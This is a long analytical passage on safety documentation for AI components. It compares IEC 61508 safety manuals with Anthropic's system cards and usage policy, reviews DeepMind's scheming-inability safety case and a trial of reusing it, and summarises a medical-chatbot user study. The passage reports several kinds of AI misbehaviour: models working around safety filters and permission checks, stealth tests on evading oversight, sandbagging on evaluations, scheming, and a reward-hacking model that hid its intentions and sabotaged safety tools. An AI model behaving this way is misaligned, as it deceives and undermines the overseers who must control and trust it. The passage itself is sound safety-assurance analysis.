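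Even a long list of assumptions may be incomplete. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) points out that safety standards require techniques for finding assumptions about a component's context, but leave implicit the argument that these techniques find them all. It recommends an assurance case, a broader term for a safety case, in which the maker has to state that argument explicitly. This can't guarantee a complete list, but it gives a reviewer specific claims to challenge. For example, a reviewer could challenge the claim that BH has a large margin by asking how large it is.

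### New editions of the standards

Voting on the final text of the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026). The new edition is likely to be published in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page, and the 2010 edition applies until then.

The safety manual seems likely to keep its role, since IEC's 2025 draft of part 3 still had a binding Annex D on the manual's purpose, its contents and how its claims are justified.

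The rules for reusing existing software are changing more. The third edition includes the requirements of the 2016 technical specification, which allowed proven-in-use claims only at SIL 1 and SIL 2. It extends those requirements to software for SIL 3 and SIL 4, though a service record alone may not be enough at those levels. IEC has also revised the standard's explanation of proven in use and added examples. According to IEC, Part 2 gains requirements on common-cause failures. A failure of this kind disabled both of Ariane 5's navigation units.

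The aviation guidance has stayed the same for much longer, and the FAA still lists its 2004 circular as active. For cars and railways, Myklebust and Stålhane used the 2018 editions of ISO 26262 and EN 50129.

Part 1 of the new IEC 61508 also clarifies that the standard's requirements on artificial intelligence, human factors and security are limited to the analysis of hazards and risks. Otherwise, it refers readers to guidance outside the standard.

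## Model cards and usage policies compared with a safety manual

IEC 61508 refers readers elsewhere for most questions about AI, so a company that builds on a general-purpose model has to rely on what the model's developer publishes. That is usually a *system card*, which describes the model and its test results; a *usage policy*, which sets the terms for using it; and technical documentation for programmers. These documents cover much of what a safety manual contains but leave out most of what the company needs to work out how often its own product will fail.

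### From the model card to the system card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that every trained model come with a *model card*, a page or two on its intended uses, its unsuitable uses and its test results for different groups of people. One example card, for a program that detected smiles in photographs, gave error rates by age and gender. A program with one job has few uses, so a short card can cover them.

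Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos blocks fewer and is available only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic tested whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon or break into computers, how it responds to harmful requests, whether it misleads users or evades oversight, and how well it does at work ranging from programming to healthcare. Anthropic released version 5.2 in November, and its card seems to have much the same sections, judging by *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a review by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

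Anthropic seems to have written the card mainly to explain why it considered the model safe enough to release. It has committed to testing its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing the findings, which fill the card's first long section. A customer can learn a lot from these findings, but a safety manual sets out what the customer has to do to use the component safely.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which sets terms for everyone who uses the company's models, is closer to that question. It bans some uses for everyone, such as developing weapons, and allows others, such as medical or legal advice to individuals, if the customer takes certain precautions. Anthropic can suspend or cut off customers who break the terms. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*, an outside analysis, dates the current version to 12 November 2026.

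### Item by item

The table compares the Fable 5.1 card and the current usage policy with the main items of a safety manual.

| Item in a safety manual | What Anthropic publishes | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The card names the model and its two configurations, and states which one each test used | Present |
| Limits of use | The policy forbids some uses and sets conditions on others, but does not list tasks for which the model is too unreliable | Partial |
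| Failure modes | The card describes many, such as asserting false claims when a customer's instructions ask for it | Present |
| Failure rates | The card gives rates for Anthropic's tests and its internal use, but none for a customer's task | Partial |
| Ways to detect failure | The policy requires a human reviewer for high-risk advice, but offers no method for recognising a wrong answer | Partial |
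| Tests the integrator must run | No section of the card and no clause of the policy sets any | Absent |
| Measures the integrator must add | The policy requires human review, disclosure and, for machinery, independent safety limits | Present |
| Notice of changes | Anthropic has logged corrections to a card, but the policy gives no notice period | Partial |
| Evidence | The card has extensive results, mostly from Anthropic's own tests | Present |

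The card describes failure modes as openly as a good safety manual does. Anthropic reports that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than its Claude Opus 5 model. Monitoring of internal use also caught it working around safety filters and broken permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A company that generated a million outputs would see fewer than 100 such cases, but only if its work resembled Anthropic's and its monitoring was equally good.

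Many of the results also depend on conditions that an integrator may not share. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1, which most customers can't get. Fable has the same underlying model and stricter safeguards, so this probably matters little. A more important condition is the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. On Anthropic's website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. An integrator writes its own system prompt, so it can't count on that improvement unless it includes similar instructions and tests them.

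Developers can also test a model with fewer safeguards than the product has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent, which carries out tasks by itself. These tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production, and Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Customers who use it with those safeguards should see fewer harmful actions, but they can't tell how many fewer from the refusal rate alone.

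Outside testers cover only part of the card. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to judge whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to assess the model's alignment or whether Anthropic had complied with its own policies. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. The evaluation is useful evidence on one risk but has little bearing on whether a hospital or a bank can rely on the model.

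The developer documentation partly fills the gap on testing. Anthropic's summary table for Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, directs readers to that documentation for guidance on integration. In 2025 it advised customers to set measurable targets and to build tests that mirror the real mix of tasks, including unusual cases. It also suggested letting the model admit when it doesn't know. This advice is sound, and matching the real mix of tasks addresses the same point about operational profiles that showed why the argument from past service fails. But a customer can ignore the advice and still comply with every term, whereas an integrator who skips a test that a safety manual requires can no longer rely on the maker's claims.

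### Machinery that a model controls

The part of Anthropic's usage policy most like a safety manual covers equipment that acts on a model's output without human approval. It applies to vehicles, industrial machines, medical devices and anything else that could injure someone. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. If the connection to Anthropic's service fails, the equipment must stop or stay in a safe state. Limits on speed, force, temperature or dose must come from the equipment itself or from "a controller independent of model output".

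The Therac-25 would not have met that last condition. The overdoses at Tyler happened too quickly for an operator to prevent with a stop button, but an independent limit on the dose could have prevented them.

The policy sets no response time for the person watching, and no reasonable figure exists for fast machinery. Safety there has to come from the independent limits, which can work without anyone estimating how often the model errs. The policy has no equivalent for advice, because no simple device can detect a wrong medical recommendation.

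### A hospital triage assistant

Suppose a hospital uses Claude to build an assistant that reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and suggests how urgently each patient needs a doctor. Anthropic classifies triage as a high-risk use, so a qualified person must "meaningfully review" each suggestion before anyone acts on it and have the authority to change it. The hospital must also tell patients that it used AI. The reviewer remains responsible for the result.

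This settles who answers for a mistake. To estimate how many mistakes will reach patients, the hospital needs four numbers:

- *N*, the number of patients a year;
- *u*, the share of them who are urgent;
- *e*, the share of urgent patients whom the assistant wrongly rates as able to wait;
- *c*, the share of those errors that the reviewing nurse catches.

The number of urgent patients left waiting is then

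*N* × *u* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

As a hypothetical example, if the hospital sees 50,000 patients a year, 5% of them urgent, and the assistant gets 4% of the urgent cases wrong, it makes 100 dangerous errors a year. If nurses catch 90% of these errors, 10 urgent patients are left waiting, compared with 50 if nurses catch half. The hospital could comply with the policy in either case, because Anthropic sets no minimum for the share of errors caught (*c*) and no maximum for the error rate (*e*).

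The hospital knows *N* and *u* from its records, but *c* is hard to guess. One hundred dangerous errors in 50,000 suggestions is one in 500, so a nurse who reviews 60 patients a shift would see one about every eight shifts. After a week of sensible suggestions, the nurse may well start to approve them quickly. Boeing made a similar assumption about pilots, but it at least wrote down a figure, 4 seconds, that someone could have tested.

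Speed also matters in the hospital, because patients wait for a decision until the nurse has reviewed the assistant's suggestion. If the assistant handles 30 patients an hour and the nurse can check only 20, the backlog grows by 10 an hour. After three hours, 30 patients are waiting, and a new patient with a heart attack waits an hour and a half for review unless the nurse hurries or takes patients out of order. A safety manual could address this by limiting the number of patients per reviewer, or by requiring the assistant to send patients with certain symptoms straight to a doctor.

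The Fable 5.1 card does include healthcare results, including some from HealthBench, a benchmark that scores answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors. The hospital can't turn such a score into *e*, because a model could meet most of the criteria and still mistake an unusual heart attack for indigestion, and because the benchmark's mix of questions differs from the hospital's mix of patients.

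No safety manual could supply *e* for this hospital either, because Anthropic has never seen its patients. Similarly, a valve maker can't classify a valve's failures as safe or dangerous without knowing the system it will be used in. But Anthropic could report which kinds of symptom description its model handles worst and how much the wording changes the answer, and could specify a test that the hospital has to pass before using the assistant.

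By the 3/*n* rule, showing with 95% confidence that *e* is below 1% takes 300 urgent patients with no dangerous errors. If 5% of patients are urgent, that means running about 6,000 patients through the assistant while nurses triage them as usual.

The hospital might avoid the policy's requirements altogether by having the assistant summarise each patient's symptoms and leaving the nurse to set the priority, because Anthropic exempts internal summaries that aren't themselves the final recommendation. But if a summary omits chest pain, the nurse may make the same mistake the assistant would have made, with less chance of noticing it. A hazard analysis would trace how the missing symptom could affect the patient's priority, whereas the policy's requirements depend on who makes the recommendation.

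Anthropic has also changed which uses its high-risk rules cover. *Updating our usage policy*, which first added the rules, included products that affect healthcare decisions. Anthropic's later *Usage policy update* limited the rules to output that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses, so they might not have applied to a triage tool used only by nurses. The current policy has no such limit and covers any high-risk recommendation that someone uses to make a decision about an individual. The same tool, with the same risks, could therefore have been covered, then exempt, then covered again without any change to the model.

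### Updates, pinned versions and retirement

Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so the gaps were 12 and 10 weeks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertised a lower price and up to 30% faster output, which gives customers a reason to switch.

A newer version can be better overall and still break an assumption that a product relies on. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. It gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same. If the hospital had arranged for a nurse to take over whenever the assistant said it didn't know, and the change carried over to triage, the nurse would take over less often after the update. Some cases that used to reach her would get a wrong answer instead.

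An integrator can avoid sudden changes by *pinning* a version, which means requesting one particular model by its exact identifier. In its 2025 developer documentation, Anthropic offered dated identifiers for this purpose and promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. The hospital sees 2,500 urgent patients a year, or about seven a day, so it would need 44 days to test a replacement on 300 of them. That fits within the 60 days, but if the assistant makes one dangerous error during the test, the hospital would need about 474 urgent cases to support the same claim, which would take 69 days.

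Replaying old cases is much faster. If the hospital keeps a few hundred past cases with known outcomes, it can run them through a new version of the model in an afternoon. It would have to avoid tuning its instructions to fit those cases, because it would then learn little from them about how the model handles new patients.

Pinning a model version may not hold constant everything that affects the answers. Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its safeguards would pass queries on some topics to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and sometimes with harmless requests. That average covers all customers, and a hospital that asks about infections and poisons might well trigger the biology safeguards more often. It would then get some of its answers from a model it had not meant to use.

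Safeguards can also change after release. Anthropic added a list of changes to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 two days after publishing it. Most were small, such as fixes to mislabelled charts, but in one Anthropic noted that the earlier text had described the initial version of a set of safeguards. A dated list like this gives an integrator, such as a hospital, what it needs, provided that someone there reads it and knows which changes call for a new test.

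A customer can lose access to a model without useful notice. According to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page in Bike4Mind's software documentation, Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June 2026, three days after their release, following a US government export-control directive. Anthropic's policy requires machinery to reach a safe state if the connection fails, but has no such rule for advice. The hospital would therefore have to decide for itself how to triage patients if the assistant stopped responding.

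An integrator that pins a model version can check the identifier, rerun its saved cases and log what the assistant suggested and what nurses changed. It can't inspect the model or the safeguards on Anthropic's servers, so it depends on Anthropic to announce changes that the integrator's tests don't detect.

### What EU law requires developers to tell integrators

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that plan to build on them. Under Article 53, this documentation should give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

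The minimum contents listed in Annex XII include the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the release date, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the technical means needed for integration, and information about the training data. Much of this corresponds to the interface and installation entries in a software safety manual. The annex does not mention error rates, known faults or tests that the integrator should run. The Act does require a detailed account of test methods and results for the most powerful models, but this goes in the file that developers keep for regulators.

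The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that developers can sign to show how they comply. Anthropic lists the code among the rules its compliance framework covers. The code's transparency chapter provides a standard form for the documentation. Signatories also agree to answer integrators' requests for further necessary information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. A hospital could ask where the model does badly on descriptions of symptoms, although the developer can protect confidential information and may never have measured the model's performance on them.

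Someone who modifies a model can take on the developer's duties, but only if the modification is large. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A hospital that trains the model further on a few thousand of its own records would use a tiny fraction of this, and writing a system prompt involves no training. Those who cross the threshold have to document only their modification. Computing power is easy to measure, which makes it a convenient legal threshold, but it is a poor guide to how much a modification affects safety.

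The triage assistant also falls under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover emergency patient triage. The duties for such systems had not yet taken effect in late 2026. Once they do, the provider will have to state the assistant's accuracy in the instructions for use, and a hospital that builds one under its own name counts as the provider. EU law will therefore require something like *e* for the finished product, but the minimum list for model developers contains nothing from which to calculate it.

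### How complete the documents are, and why

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 kinds of information they could disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added questions and companies in 2025. The spread in scores is more informative, because it suggests that developers could disclose far more than most do. A high score wouldn't mean a developer had given a hospital what it needs, since the index also counts disclosures about matters such as training data and computing power.

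Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reach a similar judgement from a review of the literature in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. They find that developers have adopted model cards and system cards unevenly, and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their models. They also point out that a developer can't easily list every use in advance, because what a model can do depends on its instructions, its tools and the software around it. Makers of valves have this difficulty to a lesser degree.

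Developers give changing risks as a reason for the present form of their documents. Anthropic argues that risks change as models become more capable and reach new settings, so its methods of assessment must change too. It calls its usage policy a "living document" for much the same reason. When it introduced the rules for high-risk uses, it explained that some decisions have serious consequences and require specialised expertise. In a hospital, nurses and doctors have that expertise, so it makes sense to give them the final say.

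Confidentiality is another reason, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accepts that it is often legitimate. But the paper argues that public documents can't justify trust by themselves, because they rarely include the exact conditions of a test or enough detail to judge whether its result applies elsewhere. Readers also can't tell whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. The paper proposes that independent auditors examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions.

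A developer can't predict every use and may have good grounds for keeping its training methods secret, which helps explain some of the gaps. But neither reason prevents it from recommending a minimum test for triage, a use Anthropic already names in its policy, or from warning that a reviewer needs enough time to disagree. Publishing an error rate might also expose a developer to complaints from customers who got worse results, which may partly explain why such figures are scarce.

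Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when one of them no longer holds. The FAA's acceptance letter for reusable software similarly lapses if anyone changes the software. AI products change much more often than aircraft radios, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

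## A trial of reusing a developer's safety case in another company

A safety case could be more useful to an integrator than a system card because it states an argument and its assumptions. In older industries, a component's maker often writes a safety case, and the integrator uses it as part of the safety case for the whole system. In 2026 a small team tried this with a safety case from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The attempt failed, mainly because the case relied on conditions inside Google.

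### DeepMind's argument

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by *scheming* (covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend) only if it had both basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human. They tested it on practice tasks and concluded that it lacked at least one of these.

*Situational awareness* is a model's ability to discover and use facts about its own deployment, and *stealth* is its ability to get around oversight. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which applies the same argument to a later model, describes one test of each. In the awareness test, the model must write a long answer, but a settings file restricts it to short ones, so it has to notice the limit and change the file. In the stealth test, it handles customer support tickets and can work faster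 by breaking the rules, but loses points if an occasional check catches it. Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of the 11 awareness challenges and 1 of the 4 stealth challenges.

A scheming model would need great stealth only if somebody were watching well enough to catch a clumsy attempt. The case therefore has the assume-guarantee form:

oversight is as effective as it is for human employees ⇒ no severe harm from scheming

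Anyone who reuses the guarantee has to show that the left-hand side is true in the new setting.

### What the reviewers found missing

Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues examined the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026). Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. They found the case unusually explicit for the AI industry and praised DeepMind for releasing its tests. But the case's main claim was that "AI model X in deployment Y could not cause severe harm", and the reviewers could not tell exactly what X and Y were.

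X might have been the neural network alone, or the network with its memory, tools, filters and *scaffold*, the software that gives a model instructions and permissions. The reviewers drew their own diagram of a realistic system, with eleven components, and judged that DeepMind's tests covered only the network. That judgment may be too strong, since Google ran the same kind of tests on Gemini 3 Pro with a scaffold that helped it plan. But a scaffold built for a test differs from one in daily use, where a model can read facts about its deployment in notes saved from earlier sessions instead of having to work them out.

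Y was an "internal deployment". This could have meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. The paper did not specify which teams would use the model, for what tasks or under what oversight. These details matter because sabotaging an update to billions of phones does much more damage than sabotaging a laboratory experiment.

DeepMind expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months, but did not tie this period to anything measurable. In the meantime its engineers would be trying to improve planning and situational awareness, which make a model more useful, and success would make one of DeepMind's assumptions false. The reviewers wanted the case to state what behaviour would show that it no longer applied.

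The reviewers also challenged DeepMind's assumption that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe damage. They cited Knight Capital's trading losses and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Neither disaster required stealth. Knight is the weaker example, because its loss was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers chose as a threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike crash exceeded that threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with sabotage, but a saboteur could presumably cause damage in the same way if the harmful change looked like an honest mistake.

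DeepMind had little part in the review. Phuong clarified the main claim before the work began, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had deliberately made the claim broad because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the argument depended heavily on oversight, even though it was supposed to be about what the model could not do.

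Google was cautious about the argument in its Gemini 3 Pro report, where it called this approach to misalignment exploratory and set no explicit criteria for acceptable risk. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published ten days before the date on the review, gives the argument a firmer role. Once a model has enough stealth and awareness that Google can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from high-risk uses inside the company. This addresses part of the reviewers' complaint, since Google would have to look at where it uses the model. But the framework governs Google's own decisions, so a customer would still have to assess its own product.

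### The robot maker

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to build on the case at an imaginary company called RobotCorp. The company makes robots that work alongside people in places such as car factories, and its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. A team of four played the safety experts and decision-makers over 12 weeks, supported by a team leader and the developer of the method they were testing. The method is meant to show whether a decision-maker understands a safety case, so reuse was a secondary question.

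RobotCorp wanted the probability that the agent would cause unacceptable harm to be below 1 in 10,000 over three months of use. The team divided this allowance among malicious people, mistakes by the agent and scheming:

1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + 1/40,000 = 1/10,000

DeepMind's case covered only scheming, so it could have supported at most a quarter of the allowance. Ordinary programming errors seem a more likely danger for a robot maker, and the team left those to a separate safety case that it did not write. The team also admitted that it had not derived the 1 in 10,000 figure from anything.

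The table compares what DeepMind's case offered with what RobotCorp needed for its own.

| Subject | DeepMind's case | RobotCorp's need |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with or without tools and memory | A named model version with RobotCorp's scaffold and permissions |
| Setting | Internal deployment, not defined | Product development at a robot maker |
| Oversight | As effective as for human employees | A measured share of harmful changes caught |
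| Harm ruled out | Severe harm, with no threshold | A loss above $10 million, any death or more than one casualty |
| Probability | "Almost certainly incapable" | Below 1 in 40,000 for scheming |
| Duration | About four months, including immediate successors | Three months, with a new check after every change |

Oversight was the most important obstacle. DeepMind could assume that Google's staff and procedures would catch clumsy sabotage, but RobotCorp, which buys access to Gemini, has different staff and procedures. As Barrett and colleagues wrote, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". They concluded that what DeepMind called an *inability* case, in which the model could not do the harm even without safeguards, was arguably a *control* case, in which safeguards around the model prevent the harm. AECL made a similar mistake when it moved the Therac-20's software to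 a machine without the Therac-20's interlocks.

RobotCorp's team initially adopted DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well on an AI system as on people. It later withdrew the assumption because no measurement could confirm or refute it. The team replaced it with a claim RobotCorp could test by planting harmful changes in the code and counting how many its checks caught.

The harm threshold was also far too high for RobotCorp, which could not accept even one death. Ruling out billion-dollar disasters does not rule out smaller accidents. The $1 billion figure came from the reviewers, so the hundredfold gap between it and RobotCorp's $10 million isn't evidence of DeepMind's position. But DeepMind had written in another paper that a self-driving car crash would not count as severe harm, so a robot killing one factory worker presumably wouldn't either.

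Finally, the case had unresolved objections, including some that DeepMind had raised itself. For example, a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, in which case a low score would be weak evidence that it lacked the ability. (Google later looked for this in Gemini 3 Pro and found no examples, although the model sometimes recognised that it was in an artificial environment.) Of the 18 objections in the team's table for RobotCorp's safety case, 11 concerned the part about what the model could not do. Such objections would apply to Google's own use of the model as much as to a customer's. By contrast, the problems with oversight and the harm threshold would have blocked reuse even if DeepMind's case had been flawless for its own purpose.

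The team kept DeepMind's argument only as supporting evidence and expected to delete it from the next version. RobotCorp's own case relied instead on checks of the agent's code and on physical limits in the robots that the code could not override. This was sensible because testing could never have supported the target directly. Under the 3/*n* rule, showing a probability below 1 in 40,000 per three-month period would take about 120,000 periods without harm, or 30,000 years.

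None of the evidence for the new checks existed yet, so the team switched from deciding whether to deploy the agent to deciding whether to keep paying for the safety work.

### How far the result can be trusted

This was a role-play, with no real robots, staff or contract. It shows that DeepMind's argument, as written, does not support the conclusion RobotCorp needed, as anyone can check by comparing the two claims. It doesn't show that the coding agent would have been dangerous. A real customer might also have got some of the missing information from Google, but the team had no way to try this.

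The review and the trial are not independent. Barrett and Bloomfield worked on both, and the trial took its $1 billion threshold and many of its objections from the review. Bloomfield also helped create Assurance 2.0, the method for building and checking safety cases that both teams used. Other safety engineers might have weighed the objections differently, though they would have had the same trouble finding a description of Google's oversight.

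DeepMind may never have meant anyone to reuse the case. Its stated scope was only an internal deployment, and the reviewers could not establish whether it had supported the release of Gemini 2.5 or was exploratory research. Barrett and colleagues chose it because it was available and they had already reviewed it. Counting the failed transfer against DeepMind would be unfair, since the company had published more of its reasoning than most developers do. The result is better evidence of what customers lack than of the quality of DeepMind's research.

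### Component safety justifications

Barrett and colleagues propose that developers supply a *component safety justification* with each model. It would contain:

- the conditions under which the developer's safety claim holds and what the integrator must do to meet them, as in a safety manual;
- an analysis of how the model can fail or be attacked, with reliability data that lets the integrator judge how much each failure matters;
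- results of capability tests, tied to a particular configuration, that show how capable an adversary the integrator's safeguards must withstand.

There is a strong economic case for DeepMind to write down once what oversight it assumed. The external review took about four person-months for one argument about one kind of risk. If a thousand customers each repeated it, the work would total more than 300 person-years, and none of them would learn what oversight DeepMind had assumed.

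It is less clear what safety claim a developer could make. A claim that holds for every customer can't depend on the customer's surroundings, so it must be either that the model is unable to do the harm or that it is reliably *aligned*, meaning that it pursues only the aims its developer intended. Barrett and colleagues expect that inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable models, and they know of no safety case that establishes alignment. For those models, a developer could then supply conditions and data but no finished guarantee. The document would make it easier for each customer to build its own control case, but each would still have to build one.

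RobotCorp would also need to treat reliability data with care. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated tester was set up to provoke them. RobotCorp could not take either figure, or a benchmark score, as the failure rate of its own coding agent. A description of the situations in which the models misbehaved would probably be more useful. The paper also reports more reasoning related to scheming in Gemini 3 than in Gemini 2.5, so the data would need updating with each model.

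*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) raises the more basic difficulty that an AI system's safety depends on its context and that the system's owner often doesn't control updates to the model. A component justification could at least list the scaffolds and tools the developer tested.

To handle updates, RobotCorp tied its claim to an exact model version, scaffold and set of permissions. After any change, the agent could only propose code until the company had repeated its checks. A company that adopted new models as often as Anthropic has recently released versions of Fable would have to repeat the checks about every three months.

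Barrett and colleagues overstate the precedent when they write that every other safety-critical market provides such justifications. The FAA's scheme for reusable software, for example, is optional. Developers may also have good reason to disclose some weaknesses only to trusted customers or outside reviewers, because attackers would read a public document.

The conditions of use look like the easiest part to adopt. For its 2025 case, DeepMind could have listed the configuration it tested, the oversight it assumed, the smallest harm it considered and the test result that would invalidate the claim, all without knowing anything about RobotCorp. A customer reading that list could have seen within minutes that the case did not cover a robot in a factory.

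## Evidence that a model's safety changes with its deployment

RobotCorp could not count on Google's oversight. This would matter less if a model behaved equally well in every deployment. Researchers have tested whether it does by changing who uses a model, how developers train it, what tools it has and what it can access. The most careful measurement is a medical trial that kept the models the same but had members of the public use them, instead of giving them neatly written questions.

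### Medical advice with and without the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) started with ten medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

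The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and randomly assigned them to use one of three AI models or to a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Each participant received one or two scenarios and had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave every scenario directly to each model 60 times.

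| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The models alone had averaged 94.9%, and the table shows that the loss happened in two stages. In conversation the models mentioned a relevant condition about 0.72 times as often as they did alone, and participants' final answers contained one about half as often as the conversations did:

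0.95 × 0.72 × 0.50 ≈ 0.34

(This is only bookkeeping, since a participant could also think of a condition that the model never mentioned.)

The first loss occurred partly because participants left out important information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found such omissions in the opening messages of 16. In seven of those 16, the participant supplied more information later. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly advised to seek emergency care.

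The second loss occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than they would have by picking from the models' suggestions at random.

The control group did better at naming conditions, with odds 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people using models named a relevant condition, their odds were 1 to 2, or 0.5. The control group's odds were then 0.88, which corresponds to

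0.88 / (1 + 0.88) ≈ 47%

On this task, people were better off without a model that could do it almost perfectly by itself.

But the fall from 95% to 34% probably exaggerates the loss of safety, because a patient can go to hospital in time without knowing the name of the illness. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and the people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%. This gap is much smaller, and for Llama 3 it could have been due to chance. People with models also chose the right action about as often as the control group did.

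Bean and colleagues also tried two tests that didn't require recruiting the public, and neither reliably predicted how people would do with the models. The first used 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how people did with them, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users chose the right action less than 20% of the time. In the second test, a language model played the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, a drop of 34 percentage points, compared with a drop of about 60 points for real people. The simulation also failed to predict which scenarios people would find hard. Boeing's simulator sessions had the same kind of weakness because they left out the alarms.

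The trial ran from August to October 2024, so the models it tested are old, and nobody in it was really ill. The scenarios covered common conditions and all the participants spoke English, so the results may not hold for rare illnesses or other languages. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but don't know whether the people using them will do better. A better model might reduce both losses by asking for the missing symptom and giving one clear recommendation, but a higher benchmark score isn't evidence that it does.

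The problem can remain even when the users are professionals. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than doctors without one. In both studies the AI did better alone than the doctors who used it. The hospital with the triage assistant needs its nurses to improve on the assistant's suggestions, and these studies suggest they may not.

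### Further training, and the move from chat to agent

Further training changes the model itself, and can affect behaviour it did not target. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes an experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025. Researchers trained a model on real programming tasks used in Claude's development, and it learned to *reward hack*, or get a good score from the automatic checks without doing the work. It then hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of this.

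The original paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, also compared the model's behavior in chat and in agent tasks. The researchers gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. It then behaved well in chat-like tests but continued to misbehave in agent tasks. A company that tested this model only in chat would have wrongly concluded that the safety training had worked.

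The experiment shows that this can happen but not how often, because the researchers had deliberately taught the model about reward hacking beforehand. Safety training on a wider variety of situations helped, and so did telling the model during training that the shortcuts were acceptable, which stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other tasks. A hospital that trains a model on its own patient records is doing something quite different and may see no such effect, but it would have to check. The European Commission's threshold for a major modification wouldn't prompt it to do so.

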